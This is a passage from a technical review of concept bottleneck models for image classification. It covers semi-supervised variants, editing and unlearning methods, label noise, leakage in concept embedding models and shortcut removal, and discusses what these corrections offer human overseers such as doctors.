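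The blood cell and skin images are better tests because annotators labelled each image individually. SSCBM's strongest result is on the blood cells, where its concept accuracy of 93.98% is close to that achieved with full supervision and well above the 85.48% of a CBM trained on neighbour labels. Classifying the cells is too easy to separate the methods that learn from the dataset's own concept labels, which all exceed 99% accuracy with a tenth of those labels. On the skin images, SSCBM beats the CEM with neighbour labels by 1.4 percentage points on concepts and 3.8 on diagnosis. The test set has 395 cases, so the lead in diagnosis is about 15 cases.

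### Heatmaps and corrections

The second aim of SSCBM is to make concept predictions depend on the right part of the image. As evidence, Hu and colleagues show heatmaps for selected images, such as a savannah sparrow with the regions for "brown wing" and "multi-coloured tail" highlighted, and judge that the regions match the concepts. They do not measure how often the regions match across the test set or compare the results with those of a model trained without the alignment loss.

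CUB records where each bird's beak, wings and other parts are, which makes it possible to test whether a concept's score depends on the part it refers to. Saralajew and colleagues blurred that part and checked whether the score fell. For a fully supervised CEM, the score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. The same test on SSCBM would show whether the alignment loss changes this result.

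The labels may limit what any such loss can achieve. Saralajew and colleagues also trained a model that scores each concept from a small patch of the image, so they could see which patch it used. With the shared species labels, the patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head identifies the species well, and the species determines every label, so the model could predict wing and body concepts from the head. When they trained on the labels of individual photographs, the figure fell to 59% for head concepts and rose to 46% for body concepts.

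Hu and colleagues also tested test-time intervention, using a program that replaces predicted concepts with their true labels, starting with those that are both uncertain and important for the answer. In one example, the model gives "brown wing" a score of 0.01 and predicts a Swainson's warbler. Setting the score to 1 corrects the answer to a great crested flycatcher. On CUB, SSCBM trained with 10% of the labels starts below the fully supervised CBM and CEM, improves as the program corrects more concepts, and ends at about their level once all are correct. This is encouraging because it means the label predictor responds to corrections even though it learned from few true concept labels. But the complete set of correct concepts identifies the species on CUB, so the final level is less informative than the gain from the first few corrections.

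### Earlier and later methods

Before SSCBM, Jeeon Bae, Sungbin Shin and Namhoon Lee addressed this problem in a workshop paper with the same title, *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. They adapted standard semi-supervised methods to CBMs and added a way to limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. They reported a large saving in labelling cost without losing prediction accuracy. Hu and colleagues do not cite the paper, and describe semi-supervised CBMs as "largely unexplored".

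FixCBM replaces the neighbour search and the heatmaps with a simpler rule. It makes two altered copies of each image that lacks concept labels, one with a light change such as a flip or crop and one with stronger distortions. If the model predicts a concept with high confidence in the lightly changed copy, that prediction becomes the pseudo-label, and training pushes the model to predict the same for the distorted copy. The method ignores concepts the model predicts with low confidence. It gradually increases the weight of the loss on these pseudo-labels over the first ten passes through the data, because early predictions are unreliable.

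With 10% of the labels, FixCBM beats the rerun SSCBM on both measures on all four datasets. The largest gain is on CUB, where task accuracy rises from 66.78% to 75.92%. FixCBM also uses about a third of the memory (5.13 GB against 14.29 GB), though each pass takes slightly longer. Its advantage is less clear on the skin images, where it diagnoses 67.09% of cases correctly, compared with 66.58% for the rerun SSCBM and the 70.09% that Hu and colleagues published. The comparisons with full supervision are even weaker. A fully supervised CEM gets only 55.48% of the skin concepts right in the FixCBM experiments, compared with 77.15% in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The FixCBM paper's results also contradict its abstract's claim of higher concept accuracy than a fully supervised CEM on CUB (91.57% for FixCBM against 92.27% for CEM).

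Better image features can also help when concept labels are scarce. Debole and colleagues take features from a large pretrained vision model and fit a Gaussian process to them, a statistical method that predicts a value from nearby labelled points and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. They use this uncertainty to help decide which concepts an expert should label next. On CUB, with about 7% of the training images labelled, the method reaches a concept F1 score of 0.82 with features from CLIP and 0.89 with features from DINO. An ordinary CBM trained on the same share of labels scores 0.70. The experiments do not include SSCBM, but the gap between CLIP and DINO suggests that the choice of features strongly affects any method that copies labels between similar images.

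### A version for medical images

In a follow-up paper, *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), Yang, Xiao and colleagues, including Hu, criticise SSCBM for finding neighbours using features learned from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Two ultrasound scans with similar ImageNet features may differ in the details that matter to a doctor, in which case the pseudo-labels are wrong.

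Their model, HyperCBM, uses two hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join any number of points. The concept hypergraph joins concepts whose vectors are similar in a given image, and each concept's vector then takes in information from its group. This lets the model use the tendency of some clinical signs to occur together. The image hypergraph joins regions of a scan with similar features and blends those features. The method first picks the nearest labelled scans, then uses the blended features to weight each scan's labels. The features come from a copy of the model's encoder. The method updates this copy after each pass through the data, so the features adapt to medical images during training.

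Yang and colleagues collected 671 ultrasound scans for grading placenta accreta spectrum, a dangerous condition in which the placenta attaches too deeply to the womb. A medical vision-language model generated the 45 concepts, and two senior radiologists confirmed them. With 10% of the concept labels, HyperCBM has a concept accuracy of 81.61%, against 73.77% for SSCBM, which means three or four fewer wrong concepts per scan. SSCBM is also less accurate than an ordinary CBM (77.54%), which supports the criticism of its features. Class accuracy is 76.89% for HyperCBM and 73.78% for SSCBM, but this difference is much less certain because it amounts to about four scans in a test set of about 134. In the ablation, either hypergraph alone brings concept accuracy above 80%, and adding the other raises it by only about one point.

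HyperCBM and SSCBM perform almost equally well on SkinCon, a set of 3,205 skin images. HyperCBM gets 88.34% of the concepts and 73.99% of the classes right, and SSCBM gets 87.97% and 73.92%. Yang and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores an image with a concept higher than one without it. HyperCBM's AUC is 54.59% and SSCBM's is 53.08%, while guessing gives 50%, so neither can reliably tell which images show a given concept. Their concept accuracy is still high, presumably because most of the concepts are absent from most images.

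To check whether the diagnosis depends on the concepts, Yang and colleagues set every concept score above a threshold to zero on the placenta scans. At a threshold of 0.8, which removes only the highest scores, class accuracy falls from 72.89% to 71.26%. At 0.1, which removes nearly all the evidence that a concept is present, it falls to 56.44%. The model therefore relies on its concepts, but the test deletes both right and wrong ones, so it cannot show that a doctor's corrections would improve the diagnosis. Their only evidence for that is one breast scan, where correcting "skin thickening" changes the answer from benign to malignant.

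## What these corrections give a human overseer

Hu and colleagues argue for editing the model because, unlike a test-time intervention, an edit should also correct later cases. How much this helps a human overseer depends on where the error comes from.

### A fault that comes back

Suppose a hospital uses a CBM to grade arthritis from knee x-rays, and a doctor notices that it keeps missing narrowed joint spaces on scans from one machine. Joint space narrowing matters a great deal for the grade, and it has the highest influence score on all three x-rays for which Hu and colleagues list scores. If the doctor overwrites the concept value for one patient, that patient gets the right grade, but the model makes the same error on the next scan from that machine.

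The doctor has to know the cause of an error before she can address it with an edit. If some training scans have wrong labels for joint space narrowing, she can correct them and apply the label-correction update. If the only problem is that the training set has too few scans from this machine, she has to add examples. Hu and colleagues write that ECBM "incorporates the corrected test data into the training dataset", but they derive updates only for correcting and removing data. The update for adding examples came with CCBM. It needs the grade and all ten concept labels for every new scan, so overwriting one value is not enough.

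Adding a few scans would also change the model very little. The Hessian sums the curvature over the whole training set, and the dataset has 36,369 entries, so the step from a single new scan is tiny and might not correct the prediction for that scan. The doctor still has to intervene on the current case and save corrected scans for a later edit. That edit affects predictions for every later patient, including those whose concepts the model already predicted correctly, so someone has to test the model again before using it.

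None of the editing experiments measures how often a recurring error like this one returns on new cases. The closest ones add errors to the training data, remove them and measure overall accuracy.

### Cleaning up known errors

Lin and colleagues made three damaged versions of the CUB training data. One gave 10% of the photographs a wrong species, one flipped 10% of the individual concept labels, and one flipped 10% of the concepts for a subset of the photographs. They trained a model on each version, then repaired it with CCBM or by retraining. The wrong species labels did the most harm. Removing the mislabeled photographs with CCBM raised accuracy from about 0.773 to 0.796 and the F1 score from about 0.769 to 0.782. Unlike the main comparison with retraining, this test includes the unedited model, so it shows that an edit can improve a faulty model as well as leave a working one undamaged.

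Lin and colleagues planted the errors and gave the algorithm a list of them, so the method did not find them itself. A hospital would have to find its own errors. Influence functions might help, since they can also score individual labels. But in the scores that Hu and colleagues print for a photograph of a pine warbler, the ten most influential concept labels all fall between 0.0377 and 0.0380. A person could not tell from such a list which label to check first, and neither paper tests whether wrong labels rank high.

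The improvement also came from the label predictor, which is easy to refit. The concept predictor trains only on concept labels, so the incorrect species labels had harmed only the label predictor.

Lin and colleagues write that CCBM "retains over 99% of the recovery gain". The accuracy gain is 0.023, so this would put CCBM within about 0.0002 of retraining, but they report only that the gaps are below 0.002 or 0.003. The 99% probably refers to the final score rather than the gain.

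In practice, edits are made in sequence, and each starts from an already approximate model, so errors could build up. To test this, Lin and colleagues removed the planted errors in ten rounds of 1% each. After the tenth round, accuracy for the wrong-species case was within 0.002 of retraining. Removing concepts left a larger gap, but it stayed about the same size throughout. These results are reassuring for a model that its owner corrects a few times a year. Lin and colleagues still expect that very large changes might require periodic retraining, and that models with billions of parameters may need further approximations. They tested only image classifiers with a fixed list of concepts.

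### Noisy concept labels

The best evidence for correcting the model itself comes from outside Hu's group. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label in the training data with a fixed probability and measured the accuracy of the resulting models. On CUB, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 16.6%. Flipping 20% lowered it from 74.3% to 50.4%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 4.0%. Accuracy fell less on the animal dataset AwA2, by 9.4% with 30% of the labels flipped.

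Correcting concepts at test time could not fully undo the damage from noisy training labels, because the label predictor had learned from wrong labels too. When a program corrected every concept, a model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy on CUB. Accuracy was 98.4% after training with 10% noise. With 40% noise it was only 53.1%, worse than the clean model without any corrections. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" is one of the most important concepts in the clean model but has almost no weight in the model trained with the most noise, so correcting it there hardly changes the prediction.

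Average concept accuracy hides much of this. At 40% noise, it fell only from 96.5% to 85.4%, but accuracy on about a quarter of the concepts dropped to 39.6%, while it stayed at 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the answer were all in the vulnerable group. A person reading such a model's concepts would find most of them right, but the ones that matter most to its answer would often be wrong. Park and colleagues also measured how well the model's internal representations align with the true concepts, and found that this score fell from 84.3% to 58.4%.

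These results conflict with the clean-up experiment. Park and colleagues found that wrong concept labels cause nearly all the harm and wrong species labels very little, because a linear label predictor has too little capacity to memorise them. Lin and colleagues found that wrong species labels do more harm, possibly because they planted far fewer concept errors than "10%" suggests. Hu and colleagues say that each round of the repeated edits removes one concept label from 1% of the photographs. Ten rounds would then cover about one label in 1,120, roughly a hundredth of the noise in Park and colleagues' mildest test. If so, the clean-up experiment is weak evidence of how well an edit repairs a badly labelled dataset.

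Corrections also help more when the overseer starts with the concepts the model is least certain about. With 20% noise, correcting five random concepts raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five least certain raised it to 71.2%. Park and colleagues also had the program make some wrong corrections. A few of these did little harm to models trained on clean labels, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more accuracy.

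SSCBM trains partly on pseudo-labels, some of which are bound to be wrong, and it builds on the concept embedding model (CEM), which lost more accuracy to label noise in these tests. With 20% of the labels flipped, the concept accuracy of a CEM fell from 94.7% to 79.2%, while that of an ordinary CBM with a larger network fell from 96.5% to 91.6%. Pseudo-label errors come from birds that look alike rather than from random flips, but Park and colleagues saw a similar decline when they confined errors to related concepts, such as wing colours. SSCBM gives the pseudo-labels a tenth of the weight of the true labels, so the damage is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Park and colleagues name semi-supervised training, citing SSCBM, as a way to depend less on error-prone human labels.

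Changing the training method can also help. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces the usual concept loss with one based on preference optimisation, which trains a model to rank one output above another. Models trained this way stayed responsive to interventions when labels were noisy, except at high noise rates such as 40%.

Park and colleagues expect their findings to also apply to language models with concept layers, because these models use the same two stages. They add that there are no established datasets with concept labels for such models yet, so this remains a prediction.

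### Erasing training examples

An overseer may also have to remove the influence of some training data from a model, for instance when a patient withdraws consent. To test whether an edit can do this, Hu and colleagues used a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training data. They scored 200 training photographs and 200 test photographs from CUB, with higher scores meaning that a photograph looks more like training data. The training photographs averaged 0.0635 and the test photographs 0.0495. After an edit to remove the 200 training photographs, their average fell to 0.0521.

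The edit therefore closed about 81% of the gap, but Lin and colleagues overstate this result when they describe it as "satisfying the unlearning requirement". An attacker could still confidently identify a few of the removed photographs despite the average, and a patient who asks for deletion cares about their own record. A more useful figure would be the share of removed photographs that the attack still identifies as training data while rarely misidentifying photographs that were never in the training set.

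The main text of both papers also omits the most important comparison, which is with a model retrained without the 200 photographs. Even that model might give them a somewhat different average score from the test photographs, so 0.0495 only approximates the result of complete erasure. The papers don't give scores after the edit for photographs that stayed in the training set, either. If those scores fell too, the edit may have lowered the membership scores by making the model less confident about everything, without removing anything in particular.

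### What the model relies on

Both kinds of correction assume that the concepts show what the answer depends on. Lin and colleagues offer some evidence for this by using influence functions to rank the concepts on CUB. Removing the ten most influential concepts lowered the F1 score from about 0.780 to below 0.755, while removing the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. In their main comparison, removing ten random concepts left the score at 0.779, so the ranking does much better than chance. Nine of its top ten concepts are also in the top ten of a ranking obtained by retraining without each concept in turn.

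However, the ranking describes the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues print the same top ten concepts for a black-footed albatross and a red-winged blackbird, with "orange upperparts" first. Someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular bird its label has to look at that bird's concept values and the label predictor's weights. A high rank also does not mean that a concept is a good reason for the answer, because a spurious concept that the model relies on would rank near the top. Lin and colleagues nonetheless suggest that finding low-ranked concepts prevents "over-reliance on spurious features".

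Leakage is a more serious problem, because it lets a model use information that none of its concepts describe. Suppose that crows and ravens both have black wings, and that the concept predictor outputs 0.90 for crows and 0.99 for ravens. A reader takes both values as "yes", but the label predictor can still use the difference, predicting "raven" whenever the value is above 0.95. If a birdwatcher looking at a crow correctly sets the value for black wings to 1, the prediction changes from "crow" to "raven" and becomes wrong.

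A single number per concept leaves limited room for leakage, but a concept embedding model (CEM) has a whole vector for each concept and depends on leakage for part of its accuracy. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) removed three quarters of the concepts from CUB. An ordinary CBM then identified 56.5% of the birds, while a CEM still identified 74.4%. Much of the difference must come from information outside the listed concepts.

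A CEM keeps information from the image even after a person has corrected every concept. In an ordinary CBM, an intervention replaces the concept value with a constant, such as 1, so once every concept is corrected, the prediction no longer depends on the image. In a CEM, an intervention only chooses between two vectors that the network computed from the image. If the image is unlike the training data, the vectors may be too. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the result leakage poisoning. They added speckled noise to test photographs and had a program correct the concepts. With every concept corrected, the ordinary CBM did as well on noisy photographs as on clean ones, but the CEM did significantly worse. A doctor who corrects every concept on a poor scan could still get a wrong diagnosis from an embedding-based model.

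Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each concept's vectors into a fixed part, which is the same for every image, and a part $r_i$ computed from the image $x$:

$$c_i^{\pm}=\bar c_i^{\pm}+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

Here $\bar c_i^{\pm}$ are the fixed vectors for the concept being true or false, and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the model's uncertainty about the concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model keeps 92% of the image-dependent part at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. The design works because predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images. If an image produces confident errors, the model still keeps most of the image-dependent part.

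MixCEM is about as accurate as a CEM on clean bird images (76.5% against 76.7%). On noisy photographs from a version of AwA2 with a tenth of the concepts, it beat the CEM by up to about 48% once the program had made corrections. Without corrections, both models remain fragile. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced accuracy to 29.7% for MixCEM and 24.1% for the CEM. Corrections also cannot help when the image is so poor that the expert cannot recognise the concept either.

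SSCBM is built on a CEM, so leakage poisoning probably affects it too. Its intervention test used ordinary CUB photographs and therefore can't show whether leakage poisoning occurs. The editing papers use ordinary CBMs, which avoid this failure.

### Removing a shortcut

An overseer can sometimes see that a model relies on the wrong thing, such as the background in a bird photograph. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, share Hu's diagnosis of test-time interventions. They cite her editing method as a way to remove concepts without retraining, but argue that removal alone is not enough, because the remaining concepts may still carry background information and a model that relied heavily on the background may perform badly without it.

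This objection applies to ECBM's goal as well as its approximations. If nearly all the waterbirds in the training data appear on water, a model fully retrained without the unwanted concept may still depend on the water through another concept.

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the data instead. A person marks the unwanted concepts, for example "beach" and "grass", and the model scores every training photograph for them. To find where background and class go together, CBDebug trains a small classifier to tell real pairs of background scores and classes from pairs with shuffled classes. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the photograph gets the weight $\eta/(1-\eta)$. A waterbird on water is typical of the real data, so it might have $\eta=0.2$ and a weight of 0.25. A waterbird on grass might have $\eta=0.8$ and a weight of 4. CBDebug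 also mixes other backgrounds into the typical photographs, then retrains the model on the weighted and altered set.

CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26% over the original model. This is the accuracy on the group the model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land, so it shows whether the model still relies on the shortcut. The editing papers report only overall scores, which can stay high while a small group does badly. However, Enouen and Galhotra worked with models that discover their own concepts or take them from a text list, and these concepts often include the background. A CBM with a fixed list of bird features has no "water" concept for a person to mark, even if its other concepts encode the same information. CBDebug is also slower than ECBM, whose main attraction is speed.

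### Whether people decide better

Hu's papers on editable and semi-supervised CBMs contain no user studies. The radiologists who checked HyperCBM's concept list did not use the model to diagnose patients. Lin and colleagues nevertheless write that letting experts correct a model leads to "significantly enhancing its reliability and adoption in critical decision-making processes".

A suitable study would show doctors the same scans with and without the concept display, and include cases where the model gets a concept wrong. It would measure how often doctors notice these errors and whether their final diagnoses improve. A list of familiar medical terms could help a doctor spot a mistake, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

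Enouen and Galhotra used feedback from both real people and a language model, but they measured how much the model improved, not the people's decisions. The wrong corrections in Park and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing human error, but a program chose the concepts at random. A tired doctor is more likely to repeat the same mistake than to make random ones, and an edit based on that mistake would apply it to every later patient.
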